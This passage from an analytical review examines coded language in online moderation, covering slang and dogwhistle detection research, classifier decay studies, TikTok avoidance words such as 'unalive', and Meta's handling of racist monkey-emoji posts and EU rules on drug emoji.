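The program must be given the plain words in advance. It does not need any slang to start from, which was an advance on several earlier systems, but it needs "heroin" to find the gaps where "dope" would fit. If a community never uses the plain word, or the moderators don't know that a topic exists, the program has no gaps to fill. Like the morph programs, it also needs many examples, and the smallest of the three collections had over 300,000 posts.

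Zhu and colleagues also point out that the people on these forums may not have been hiding anything, and that "pot" was perhaps just their normal word for marijuana. They add that anyone who kept writing "marijuana" there might come across as an undercover police officer. They expected their method to cope fairly well with deliberate evasion, because disguising a whole sentence would also confuse its intended readers, but they had no data to test this.

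The method did much worse in a preliminary test on racial slurs. "Pot" reliably means marijuana, but people in that collection used slurs interchangeably with general swearwords, so nearly any insult could fill the gap. The grammar-based program from 2017, which was built for hate speech, did poorly on other topics. When Zhu and colleagues ran it on their own collections, two of its first ten suggestions for drugs were right, and none of its first ten for weapons or sex. Neither method seems to be a general-purpose detector of code words.

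### Dogwhistles

A dogwhistle is a word or phrase with one meaning for the general public and another for insiders. "Cosmopolitan" is a standard example. Most people take it to mean worldly or well travelled, but it also has a long history as a hostile term for Jews.

"Skype" in Operation Google also had two meanings, but usually only one of them made sense in a given sentence. A sentence about deporting "Skypes," for example, could not be about video calls. By contrast, "The cosmopolitan elite has betrayed this country" makes sense with either meaning of "cosmopolitan." If challenged, the speaker can say that the remark was about rich people who travel a lot, which may be true.

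Programs that rely on context therefore have trouble telling the two meanings apart, because the sentence fits both. A reader may need to know who is speaking, to whom, and what else they have said. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a study of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, similarly notes that the text doesn't contain the information needed to interpret words whose meaning depends on the speaker's relationship to a community.

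In 2023 Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues published *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, with a glossary of over 300 dogwhistles. They found that hateful sentences tended to get past automatic toxicity detectors when a dogwhistle replaced a more open term. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar but small effect with slang. When they replaced plain drug names with slang in 1,000 sentences, the average toxicity score from Perspective, Google's detector, fell from 0.209 to 0.178. For weapons it barely moved, from 0.235 to 0.232. The effect was small partly because the plain sentences already had low toxicity scores.

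A moderator can learn from a glossary that "cosmopolitan" has a second meaning, but not which meaning a speaker intends. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Julia Kruk and colleagues used language models to separate coded uses of known dogwhistles from ordinary ones, and built a collection of 16,550 examples from political speech and social media. The collection is useful for training and testing, but it has the same limits as the glossary because the search began with phrases that somebody had already recognized.

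People are not very consistent at this either. For *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), three native speakers labeled 10,000 Persian tweets for hate speech. Indirect hatred most often took the form of a cultural or historical allusion, and this was also where the annotators agreed least. Their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mainly because some recognized an allusion that others missed. This disagreement limits how reliable a classifier trained on their labels can be.

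Insiders often learn these codes in public. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes how some commenters explained to others how to use dogwhistles correctly under a TikTok video about Elon Musk's gesture at an event for Donald Trump's inauguration. The researchers hand-picked this one video and manually selected examples from its 131,000 comments, so the study doesn't show how common such lessons are. But a code that strangers have to learn can't be kept entirely secret, because a moderator who reads the same comments can learn it too.

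### How quickly a classifier goes out of date

If people keep changing their words, a classifier that stays the same should get worse. Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) made the best-known measurement of this in *Time of Your Hate*, using Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. They trained an Italian version of BERT on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested it without retraining on roughly 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019.

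They scored it by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of hateful tweets that the classifier catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In six months the F1 score on hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330. The score for an older kind of classifier, similar to the one Magu and colleagues used, fell from 0.540 to 0.256.

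The loss was all in precision, which fell from 0.600 to 0.218, while recall rose from 0.535 to 0.707. This may not be the rapid decay it looks like, because the share of hateful tweets in the monthly samples also dropped, from 32.5 to 8.6 per cent. Precision falls when hateful tweets are rarer, even if the classifier is as good as before.

Rough arithmetic with the published figures shows how much this matters. In September the classifier caught 53.5 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the others. If it had gone on making mistakes at exactly these rates, the smaller share of hateful tweets in February would have brought its F1 score down to about 0.32. That is slightly below the 0.330 it actually scored. The famous drop is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier had become worse at its job. (Florio and colleagues do mention the falling share as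 a likely factor in the last two months. They also suspect that the annotators had become less consistent, because their instructions used examples from earlier years.)

Comparing models on the same month's tweets avoids this problem. Florio and colleagues also trained the Italian model on about 10,000 tweets from September to January, and it scored 0.429 in February, against 0.330 for the version trained on old tweets. The newer training data helped, but some of the gain may be unrelated to its date, because the older collection cut tweets off at 140 characters and the newer one did not.

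The study also doesn't point to code words as the cause. To see what had changed, Florio and colleagues looked for words that were much more frequent in each month's tweets than in the old training data. The list for January 2019 included many references to Sea-Watch, a rescue organization whose ship the Italian government was refusing to let into port. The classifier was processing tweets about new events, and the words for those events were mostly used in their normal sense.

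A more recent study, *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), has a similar difficulty. It tested 20 language models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.762 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.603 on those from 2022. But GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, after all the posts were written, so an early training cutoff can't explain the drop.

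The share of hateful posts changed here as well. One small model scored zero on hateful posts in every year, evidently because it called everything harmless. Its scores on the harmless posts imply that about half of the sample was hateful in 2017 and about 29 per cent in 2022. That shift alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score on hateful posts to around 0.63, even if it had misjudged each kind of post as often as before. Only a small further decline is left for changes in language to explain.

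Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ran a test that isolates the effect of vocabulary much better. They took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage or an old word used in a new sense, keeping the sentence's meaning the same. A reliable classifier should give both versions the same label. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4 per cent of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so for more than 10 per cent. The substitutes were mostly everyday words such as "doomscrolling", and nobody had chosen them to get past a filter, so the rate for code words could well be higher.

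The Persian tweets in *ParsHate* cover a longer period, with 1,000 from each year between 2013 and 2022. Existing Persian classifiers reached an F1 score of 79 per cent on the whole collection but had more trouble with the earlier years. Evidently a gap in time can reduce accuracy in both directions, since a program that has learned recent usage may misread older posts. While building their lexicon, Franzese and colleagues also found that language models tended to treat a word that is offensive now as if it had always been offensive, so they hid the word and showed the model only its dictionary definitions.

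Researchers often say that meanings drift faster than moderation systems are updated. *Policy Over Purpose* states this as an expectation for youth slang and platform-specific vocabulary but does not measure it. Checking the claim would require knowing when a word took on its new meaning and when a platform's classifier could first detect that meaning. None of these studies has the second date, because they test fixed models in a laboratory and platforms seldom publish when they retrain theirs.

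The claim is plausible for particular words at particular times, but unproven as a general rule about hate speech or drug slang. The boogaloo movement was using several names within months, while Meta audits its slur lists once a year, though staff can add words between audits. Other codes seem to change more slowly. When Magu and colleagues checked the accounts that used the Operation Google words most often, they found no new code words, and they expected new ones to catch on only gradually.

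Even where updates are slow, that may not be why most hateful posts stay online. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined a single day of posts on Twitter and found that the platform had failed to promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. It attributes this to how platforms allocate their moderation resources, not to a limit on what software can detect. Recognizing every code word would not have helped with these posts, because their meaning was already plain.

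## TikTok, "unalive" and the spread of avoidance words (2020 to 2026)

### From a cartoon joke to ordinary speech

The verb "unalive" began as a joke in a cartoon. In a 2013 episode of *Ultimate Spider-Man*, the mercenary Deadpool announces that he will "unalive" a villain, then explains to a puzzled Spider-Man that he can't say "the k-word" out loud. The language bloggers at Grammarphobia (2024) found no earlier use of the verb. (The adjective is much older. It meant lifeless or unaware in the 1820s, but people rarely use it that way now.)

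For several years, mostly comic-book fans used the word, usually for cold or listless people, according to Truthdig's *‘Unalived’ by a Thousand Cuts*. Aleksic told WILL, a public broadcaster in Illinois, that a 2018 meme about the online game Roblox reworked the Spider-Man joke. People who discussed mental health on TikTok then took up the word so they could tell their stories and share resources. Grammarphobia dates its arrival on TikTok to early 2021, and by April 2022 Lorenz was describing it as common in online videos.

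Children were soon saying "unalive" aloud. *Online, ‘unalive’ means death or suicide* (CKPG Today, July 2023) quoted Emily Litman, who teaches English as a second language in Jersey City. Her pupils complained, "I feel so unalive," when they lost their phones. Litman thought some of them might never have heard the English word "suicide".

"Unalive" has also reached more formal settings. In summer 2024, the Museum of Pop Culture in Seattle displayed a panel saying that the musician Kurt Cobain "un-alived himself", and changed it after complaints. That September, Newsweek quoted a dog owner who said her dogs didn't "unalive the skunk", which Merriam-Webster now includes as an example of the word's use. Aleksic has described school essays in which Hamlet contemplates "unaliving himself". These anecdotes help to date the word's spread but can't show how many people use it outside social media.

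### What creators altered, and why

The nineteen interviews by Klug and colleagues are the most detailed account of why creators use such words. The researchers compiled 70 coded words and emoji from news articles and social media, searched TikTok for each one, and wrote to 198 people who had used one in its coded sense. Fewer than one in ten agreed to an interview. Those interviewed were aged 19 to 32, lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Sixteen of them were white.

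Most of the creators said they were trying to protect videos that TikTok's rules allowed. TikTok removed one creator's educational video about sexual assault, which contained the written word "harassment", because it classed the video itself as harassment. The same creator lost another video after saying "Nazi". A sex educator had a diagram of a vulva removed but kept seeing explicit material that stayed up. Creators who talked about LGBTQ+ life believed that the word "lesbian" alone could get a video removed or hidden.

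The creators complained that the software ignored context, acted at random, missed real violations and treated some groups worse than others. All nineteen said they had less trouble after changing their wording, but none had a comparison group. One creator reported that TikTok hid a video on LGBTQ+ issues ten times, then showed the eleventh upload, which used a lot of algospeak. Either the coded words or the repeated uploading may have helped.

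The linguists Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett found seven kinds of avoidance words on TikTok. Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues list them in *Among the New Words* (2024), a column in the journal American Speech. The examples below come from that column.

| Kind of wording | Example | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, symbols or emoji for letters or words | "qu33r" | queer |
| A changed sound | "seggsy" | sexy |
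| Familiar word parts in a new combination | "unalive" | kill |
| A different word or phrase | "grippy sock hotel" | psychiatric hospital |
| Swapped first sounds | "woke smeed" | smoke weed |
| Letters read in a new way | "LeG BooTy" | LGBT |
| A word with a similar rhythm and similar sounds | "hydrophobic" | homophobic |

"Grippy sock hotel" makes sense only to a reader who happens to know that psychiatric wards often give patients socks with rubber grips.

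In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), Calhoun says that users of every background altered their words, but that those most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. Hughes and colleagues go further and call such creators the main inventors of these altered words. That may be right, but the finding depends on where the linguists looked for examples.

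People also use avoidance words for reasons other than fear of moderation. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), found that the words had spread to posts with little risk of censorship, where people used them to be inventive, make a social comment or show their politics. Hughes and colleagues say Tumblr doesn't monitor text, but they mention people who censor their own words there.

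An avoidance word can gain a second use, as "le dollar bean" did. Somebody wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian", and TikTok's text-to-speech voice read the dollar sign aloud. A lesbian couple posted a video with the mispronunciation, and many lesbian users adopted it as a name for themselves. They would have a reason to keep using it even if TikTok promised never to penalise the word "lesbian".

### Were the words ever necessary?

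A YouTube spokesman told BBC News for *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) that the company "does not have a list of banned or restricted words". Meta and TikTok also denied suppressing posts for using particular words. All three companies say they remove or restrict posts only for breaking published rules, and tell users when they do.

The denials are hard to accept if taken literally. Meta itself has published a description of how its staff compile lists of slurs. In 2022, Klug and colleagues searched TikTok for their 70 terms, and three of them, "ouid" (weed), "sewer slide" (suicide) and "kermit sewer slide" (also suicide), brought up a reminder of the rules or a crisis line instead of videos. TikTok was evidently blocking coded words in searches as well as plain ones.

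A search for "unalive" did return videos, including one about suicide awareness. TikTok's staff had noticed "sewer slide", so it is hard to believe they missed "unalive". BBC News asks why TikTok wouldn't have suppressed the word by now if it wanted to limit videos about murder. The search results strengthen that question, because they suggest that a company can know what a coded word means and still choose to allow it.

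A few people have tested changes in wording while keeping everything else the same. In 2019 a group of YouTubers uploaded very short videos under thousands of different titles. A video could lose its advertising if its title contained a word such as "gay" or "lesbian", and replacing that word with "happy" restored the advertising. YouTube denied having a list of LGBTQ+ words that triggered the penalty.

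In July 2021 Ziggi Tyler, a Black TikTok creator, filmed a similar comparison in his profile on the site's Creator Marketplace, where advertisers look for creators to hire. The phrase "Black success" produced a warning and "white success" did not. TikTok said its hate-speech filter had reacted to "Black" together with "audience", which contains the letters "die", an example of the Scunthorpe problem. In 2022, reporters at German public broadcasters posted test comments on TikTok and found that those containing words such as "Auschwitz" were hidden from other users. TikTok acknowledged errors.

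So the creators' suspicion had some basis. Software on these platforms reacted to individual words, including some harmless ones. But most users of "unalive" worry that TikTok gives a video fewer viewers if someone in it says "kill". The tests don't show whether it does, because they covered only titles, profiles and comments.

In 2019, leaked documents that people often cite showed that TikTok had told moderators to hold back videos by people who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a blunt measure against bullying and said it had ended. Leaked rules also banned live streams that criticised governments, though TikTok said this didn't apply in the United States. In 2023 the company admitted that staff could boost chosen videos by hand. These documents are good evidence of hidden interference and a good reason to distrust the companies' assurances, but coded words would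 not have helped people whom moderators had judged by their looks.

Individual penalties are just as hard to trace to a particular word. TikTok removed several of the comedian Alex Pearlman's videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in a single day, while the same videos stayed up on Instagram and YouTube. He started calling Epstein "the Island Man", but he never learned which rule he had broken. In India, Meta told the sexual-health educator Tanaya Narendra that it would stop recommending her account to people who didn't follow her. Hindustan Times' *Seggs, grape, unalive* reports that she changed her vocabulary instead of spending time on appeals, and now sometimes calls sex "boing boing". But Meta had flagged some of her videos for sexual content, and changing her words may not help if its system can recognize the subject of a video without them.

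YouTube's advertising rules make the same distinction between subject and wording. In January 2026, YouTube relaxed its rules on suicide and self-harm, which concerned what a video is about and how graphic it is. Child abuse and eating disorders remained restricted. Under the old rule, a gentle video about suicide could lose income even if it contained no banned words, so both YouTube's denial and the creator's complaint could be true.

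### Why people keep to a rule they have never tested

Anil Dash, a technology writer, thinks many people have only assumed the penalty exists. In *We are going to kill "unalive"* (2026), he writes that perhaps "no one is actually willing to find out" what happens if they use the plain words.

It can be sensible for creators to avoid a word without testing whether it is penalized. Suppose a creator earns $30,000 a year from an account and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that saying "suicide" in a video will destroy it. The expected loss is $30 per video. Saying "unalive" instead takes almost no effort, so the creator will choose it even while believing that the plain word is almost certainly safe.

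Losing even some viewers can also cost a creator money. According to *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023), TikTok's creator fund was open only to people with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views. A creator just above those thresholds could lose all income from the fund after a modest fall in reach.

Testing the rule is also hard because views vary widely for reasons unrelated to wording. Suppose about two thirds of a creator's videos get between just under a quarter and just over four times the typical number of views. By a standard statistical calculation, the creator would need about 75 videos with each wording to have a good chance of detecting a penalty that halved the views. Detecting a penalty of one fifth would take about 700 with each, and few people have that many videos about suicide.

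The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has described a better approach used by Tracking Exposed, a small European collective. The collective asked volunteers to install browser plugins that recorded what the platforms recommended to them, and combined these records with automated tests. Pooling data avoids the problem that one creator has too few videos. It could in principle show whether "unalive" affects how a video is recommended, but nobody seems to have published a large test of matched videos that differ only in that word.

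Without such a test, almost any result will fit the belief. A creator can credit the coded words when a video does well and, when one does badly, decide that the platform has learned the code, as many of the creators interviewed in 2022 thought TikTok had. Only a video with plain wording could contradict the belief, and the people who hold it are the least likely to post one.

In the summer of 2025, this kind of reasoning produced a new code word within days. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" there. One man at a protest told viewers that he had to call it a festival or risk losing the video. Aleksic, quoted by BBC News, saw no evidence that platforms were suppressing coverage of the protests. Viewers liked being in on the joke, so they engaged more with the "festival" videos, which became more popular than videos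 that said "protest". People then took the difference in popularity as proof of censorship.

Researchers call such beliefs about a platform's software, and the behaviour that follows from them, the "algorithmic imaginary". The belief can partly create its own evidence, because a recommendation system that favours engagement will show the coded videos to more people. A creator who said "protest" that week might well have got fewer views, and couldn't have told from the view counts alone whether this was a penalty.

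Once an avoidance word becomes a convention, its use no longer depends on the threat of moderation. A teenager who hears "unalive" from everyone else on TikTok can copy it without having any view on moderation, and Litman's pupils were using it to complain about their phones.

### Confused viewers, broken filters and lighter words

People outside the group can misread a coded word badly, because they have no reason to ask about a code they don't know exists. In January 2023 many TikTok users were using "mascara" to mean a sexual partner or experience. When a man used the word in a post about having been sexually assaulted, the actress Julia Fox thought he was talking about make-up and commented that she didn't feel sorry for him. She later apologised.

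Pearlman has the same trouble with "the Island Man", because much of his audience doesn't know whom he means. Such confusion is more serious when the reader needs help. After the US Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022, people on social media offered to take others "camping", meaning to help them reach a state where abortion was legal. Hughes and colleagues report that activists called this performative, and less useful than directing people to organisations that could help.

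Dash points out a problem that people who use these words out of consideration may not expect. Many social media users mute words they find distressing, which hides posts that contain them. Someone who has muted "rape" will still see posts that say "grape". Muting "grape" too would hide posts about fruit, and they would still have to learn the next substitute by reading it in a post they had hoped to avoid. Moderators who rely on word lists have the same problem, but an individual user has no staff to help keep the list current. A stable abbreviation such as "SA" for sexual assault causes less trouble because users only have to mute it once, and Dash does not object to it.

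The complaint that these words trivialise grave subjects is more common, and harder to assess. In *Just say what you mean*, an opinion column in a Californian student newspaper, Figueroa (2025) argues that words such as "grape" diminish victims who already feel overlooked. She also worries about people who use such words in conversation, where no company can penalise them for speaking plainly. She offers no evidence that the words make people care less, though a survivor might understandably dislike hearing rape called "grape". People also talked casually about death before TikTok. Litman remembers schoolmates saying "I just want to die" when their parents grounded them.

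Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, publishes in 32 languages. One of its managers says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags its videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. The staff therefore put numbers or symbols such as asterisks into the plain word. They avoid substitutes such as "corn" for "porn" because these may mean nothing in another language or group. Readers who don't know algospeak can still understand the altered word, although a filter they have set up themselves may miss it.

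Some people drop a subject altogether, which is a larger loss than using an awkward word and is invisible to outsiders. The Indian comedian Danish Sait filmed an episode of his YouTube series in a gun shop but never uploaded it, because friends warned that he could lose the video or the channel over the guns.

### Speaking at all

Sait's unreleased episode is close to what defenders of avoidance words think happens without them. Hughes and colleagues accept that platforms have good reason to remove death threats, but object to restricting the whole subject of death, because people with suicidal thoughts or a history of abuse then can't talk to others who have been through the same thing. WRVO's *From gr*pists to nip nops, how self-censorship shapes the language of TikTok* (2025) similarly distinguishes users who treat the altered words as a game from those who need them to describe their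 own lives.

Creators also use avoidance words to discuss race. People who describe racism have to name it, but Hughes and colleagues say that moderators may mistake phrases such as "white supremacy" for hateful language. Some Black creators write "YT soup remassy" instead, so they can discuss discrimination with less worry that a filter will flag their words regardless of context.

This defence depends on the penalties being real at least some of the time, and the interviews and the tests of titles, profiles and comments suggest that they were. A second defence doesn't depend on penalties. Some experts quoted by CKPG Today thought "unalive" might help children talk about death and suicide, and a less frightening word could do that on any platform or offline. But a child who knows only "unalive" may have trouble understanding a leaflet about suicide prevention. None of these sources compares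 how readily children ask for help using each word, which would be worth knowing before teachers encourage or forbid "unalive".

### Calls to give the words up

By autumn 2026 several writers wanted people to stop using algospeak. Grierson (2026), a student politician, called for phasing it out in *Say what?*, published in a Canadian student newspaper in September, because it causes misunderstanding, it trivialises important subjects, and the restrictions it is meant to evade may not exist.

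Dash followed on 6 October with a much angrier essay. He had heard people say "he unalived himself" in conversation, and had seen "grape" and "r*pe" throughout online discussion of rape allegations at Cornell University. He blames the platforms and their owners for the words a generation has grown up with. He wants people to "say what you mean", which he admits will take some courage.

Dash overstates some of his argument. He claims that people can't say "genocide" on any major platform, and that AI systems trained on what people write there are therefore unlikely to know much about it. But BBC News found plenty of videos about Gaza and other contested subjects, and AI developers also train their systems on books and news articles, where writers use the word freely. He is more convincing about personal filters, and about how few people have checked the rule they are obeying.

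Grierson and Dash ask for the same change, but they give creators different reasons to expect it to be safe. If the restrictions are imaginary, anyone can start saying "suicide" without losing anything. If platforms do punish plain words, as Dash partly believes, the first people to use them will be penalized, and those who depend on a small account are least able to absorb the loss. Dash doesn't face this risk on his own website, where no recommendation system decides who sees his words.

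If many people switched back to plain words at once, they would spread the risk and could compare how posts do with and without avoidance words, which no single creator can do alone. Large accounts and news organisations are better placed to start, particularly on YouTube, which has already relaxed its rules on suicide. So far, Deutsche Welle still puts an asterisk in the word.

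## Emoji codes and the rules written for them (2020 to 2026)

Computers find emoji more easily than respelled words. Each emoji has its own number in Unicode, the standard computers use to store text, and that number is the same on every device. A moderator can find every post with a particular monkey emoji by searching for its number, because users can't respell an emoji as they can a word.

Working out what the emoji means is much harder. The programs that learned to recognize "Skype" as a slur or "pot" as marijuana relied on the surrounding words, but people often post an emoji on its own, leaving only the post it answers and the people involved as clues. A rat emoji would be harmless under a photo of somebody's pet rat, but CyberWell (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against antisemitism online, describes two users who posted a rat and a devil under a Jewish influencer's family photo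 for Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish New Year.

An emoji's meaning can also depend on the language of the post. CyberWell reports that the monkey emoji often appears in antisemitic posts in Arabic, where it can allude to a passage in the Quran, but rarely in English ones. Antisemitic posts in English use a juice box instead, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell chose these examples to support its recommendations and gives no counts, but they show that a list of hateful emoji written for one language would work badly for another.

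### One emoji, several uses

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), decided on 10 February, concerns the monkey emoji. Meta set up the Board to hear appeals against the company's moderation. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't.

Much of the background is racist abuse of footballers. The Board cites a study by the players' union in England and Wales and the data company Signify. The study found more than 3,000 explicitly abusive tweets to players in 2020. Of these, 56 per cent were racist, and 29 per cent of the racist tweets, or roughly 490, used emoji.

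The Board also searched Meta's library of public content for posts with the monkey emoji from October 2024 to October 2025, and examined the 150 with the most engagement on each of Facebook and Instagram. The emoji most often accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks. In posts about Black people, some users compared them to animals, while others used the emoji to point out racism they had encountered. Some people who appeared to be Black used it about themselves or as a joke, though the Board couldn't verify who they were. Many of the football posts used it to dehumanize, often targeting a particular player, and a smaller number discussed or condemned the abuse.

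The decision gives no counts for these uses, so a moderator can't learn from it what share of monkey emoji uses are racist. Popular posts are also a poor guide to the comments under them, where one of the Board's two cases arose.

### Two posts in Meta's system

In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", and other text referred to boys becoming prominent in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. None of these elements is offensive alone, so a viewer has to combine them to see the insult. It helps to know that fans have repeatedly compared Black Brazilian players, such as Real Madrid's Vinícius Júnior, to monkeys.

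In the other case, from the same month, an Instagram user in Ireland posted a video about having seen teenagers shout a racist slur at a Black woman, and called on people to reject racism. Another user commented that they didn't support this message, wanted the situation to "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun with all the [monkey emoji] out in the street". Readers need less background to understand this comment. As in the sentence about deporting "skypes", the wording shows that the emoji must refer to people, and the video shows which people.

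| Stage | Brazilian video | Irish comment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Scored it as allowed | Could not confidently identify the language, which was English, and took no action |
| Reports from users | 12 people; Meta did not prioritize it for human review | 62 people; Meta did not prioritize it for human review |
| Appeal to Meta | Human reviewers left it up | Human reviewers left it up |
| Appeal to the Board | Meta's specialists looked again and removed it in July 2025 | Meta's specialists looked again and removed it in July 2025 |
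| Board's decision, February 2026 | Overturned the original decision | Overturned the original decision |

The decision doesn't explain why the classifier failed to recognize English. The emoji may have caused the failure, since the comment contained several monkeys, laughing faces and praying hands, which give little indication of its language. If so, they caused a problem before the classifier had started to process their meaning.

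A fault in Meta's tools sent the Brazilian video for initial assessment to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese, and prevented a proper translation. Meta told the Board that it has since fixed the routing. This initial assessment is hard to reconcile with the statement that the post was not a priority for human review, and the decision doesn't give the exact order of events.

User reports mattered more than they would have a few months earlier. Until 7 January 2025, Meta's software removed hateful posts it detected on its own. Since then, Meta has generally waited for a report from a user or from one of the outside organizations it calls Trusted Partners, except in crises and for high-risk trends. In these two cases, 74 people reported the posts, but nothing happened until some of them appealed.

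Meta also told the Board that its classifiers prioritize explicit violations to reduce the number of harmless posts they remove. This is a defensible choice, particularly for emoji, but it means that the classifiers are by design more lenient towards indirect hate speech, and hateful emoji codes are nearly always indirect.

Large language models would not have helped as Meta was using them at the time. Meta used them mainly to recheck posts that its existing classifier had already flagged for removal. This could save a harmless post from deletion, but a hateful post that the classifier missed would never reach the model. Meta confirmed that no language model had reviewed either of these two posts.

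### A rule that already applied

Meta's existing rules already covered both posts. Its public policy on hateful conduct prohibits comparing people to animals "in written or visual form" on the basis of a characteristic such as race, and lists comparisons between Black people and apes among its examples. The introduction to its rules also lets Meta remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when the context makes the meaning reasonably clear.

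Meta's guidance to reviewers is even more specific. It lists emoji, the monkey and the banana among them, that could amount to such a comparison. The list is illustrative, and reviewers must look at the whole post, including text on images, the post above a comment and the replies. Although the general rule prohibited the meaning and the internal guidance listed the emoji, the reviewers who handled the appeals left both posts up.

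Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance on emoji and the problems with language and tools. The Board thought the violations were clear. This disagreement matters because an ambiguous post calls for more information or a second reader, whereas a reviewer who misses a clear violation probably needs more time or better training. The Irish comment seems clear to anyone who reads it beneath the video. The Brazilian one is harder, because a reviewer who knew nothing about football might take it for a joke about the transfer market.

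The two cases show that a platform can have a suitable rule and know about the code, and still fail at every step up to the final appeal. They can't show how often this happens, because the Board chooses which appeals to hear and took these to examine emoji used as code.

### What the Board asked for and how Meta replied

The Board made three new recommendations. Meta should audit the data it uses to train its hateful-conduct classifiers and regularly add examples of emoji use in all languages, including new hateful uses. It should bring together its separate measures against hate campaigns to protect people whom posts target without naming them. It should also actively monitor hateful emoji before, during and just after major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup.

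Meta replied on 10 April in an update to its page on the case, *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025). It said it was implementing the first and third recommendations in full and was already following the second.

Meta said that it generally updates its training data every day, using user reports among other sources, and that the data already include hateful uses of emoji in various languages. These updates are much more frequent than the yearly audit of its slur lists. But new data help only if the labels are right, and human reviewers got it wrong in both of these cases. Unless somebody corrects such a decision, a daily update only trains the classifier on the mistake sooner.

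Meta also did not clearly promise the audit. The Board said it would consider the recommendation implemented once it had the detailed results of a first audit. Meta said only that it would "consider how to share relevant insights" in a confidential update. It's hard to see why this counts as full implementation.

Meta also said that its more advanced AI follows changing code words and emoji. For now, these newer systems will work alongside the classifiers and human reviewers, and Meta will use some of the posts the newer systems act on to train the classifiers. This could help the classifiers detect new codes quickly, or it could pass on the newer systems' errors. Meta's reply gives no figures on how accurately the newer systems interpret emoji.

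On 11 June, the opening day of the World Cup, the Board member Julie Owono assessed Meta's reply in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins* (Owono, 2026). She welcomed the commitments on training data and sporting events, and treated the confidential update as a firm promise, although Meta's wording is less definite. She objected to the answer on hate campaigns. Meta's rules against bullying protect individuals and its rules against hate protect groups, and she argued that neither covers a player whom a campaign targets without naming him. The Brazilian video, for example, names two clubs but no players.

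For the World Cup, Meta described working groups to safeguard players' accounts and said it might look for hateful posts before anyone reported them. It promised to report the results to the Board later. Meta does not appear to have published that update or any audit results. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* covers its responses up to 31 December 2025, before the decision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is beginning to deploy the more advanced AI after a period of testing. So nobody outside Meta, except perhaps the Board, can yet tell whether a similar post would now be removed sooner.

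### Drug emoji and a supposed EU duty

In April 2026 several news outlets reported that the European Union was about to require platforms to police emoji. El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* (2026) said that social networks would have to detect emoji used as code for illegal activities and could no longer claim ignorance. Gript, an Irish news site, called it a push for a "crackdown".

These stories were based on a report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators work together, had published it the previous November. It summarized the main risks on the largest platforms and what the platforms were doing about them. The official notice, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* reproduces, says that the measures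 platforms already take include automated systems that detect emoji used as code for illegal activities, such as drug sales.

Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025) had described the finding in these terms in November. On 22 April, the EU posted on social media that "some platforms" were now detecting emoji used for drug sales, and the April stories followed. El Español quotes the post in an article that presents the practice as a new obligation.

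The European Board for Digital Services (2026) states in its second annual report, dated 1 July 2026, that neither this report nor the first singles out any practice as "best" or even "good", and that nothing in the new report is guidance on how to comply with the law.

The press coverage did have some basis, though. Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content, and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The Act defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, in itself or in relation to an activity such as a sale. This includes an advertisement for cocaine, whether the seller writes the word or posts a snowflake emoji. The second report also lists emoji and slang among the ways people covertly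 trade restricted goods on social media. A platform that finds this happening widely must therefore act against it. It could do so by detecting the emoji or by other measures, and it would have the same duty if sellers stopped using emoji.

The EU notice says that later editions will say more about good practice as data on effectiveness become available. For now, it provides evidence that some platforms look for drug emoji, but not that they do it well.

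Drug sellers may be easier to identify than racists because they have to tell buyers how to buy. A snowflake emoji is more suspicious next to a price and a link to another app than under a skiing photo. The Irish commenter did not need to include such details.

### Naming signs or describing meanings

The Digital Services Act and Meta's public policy both describe what people may not do or express, which others must then recognize. Other rules name particular signs. Snap (2024), the company behind Snapchat, reported that it rejects some public content using a regularly updated list of abusive keywords, including emoji.

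Software can apply a list of signs to every post quickly, consistently and at almost no cost, and nobody has to decide what a stranger meant. But like the older keyword lists, it goes out of date as soon as people switch to another emoji.

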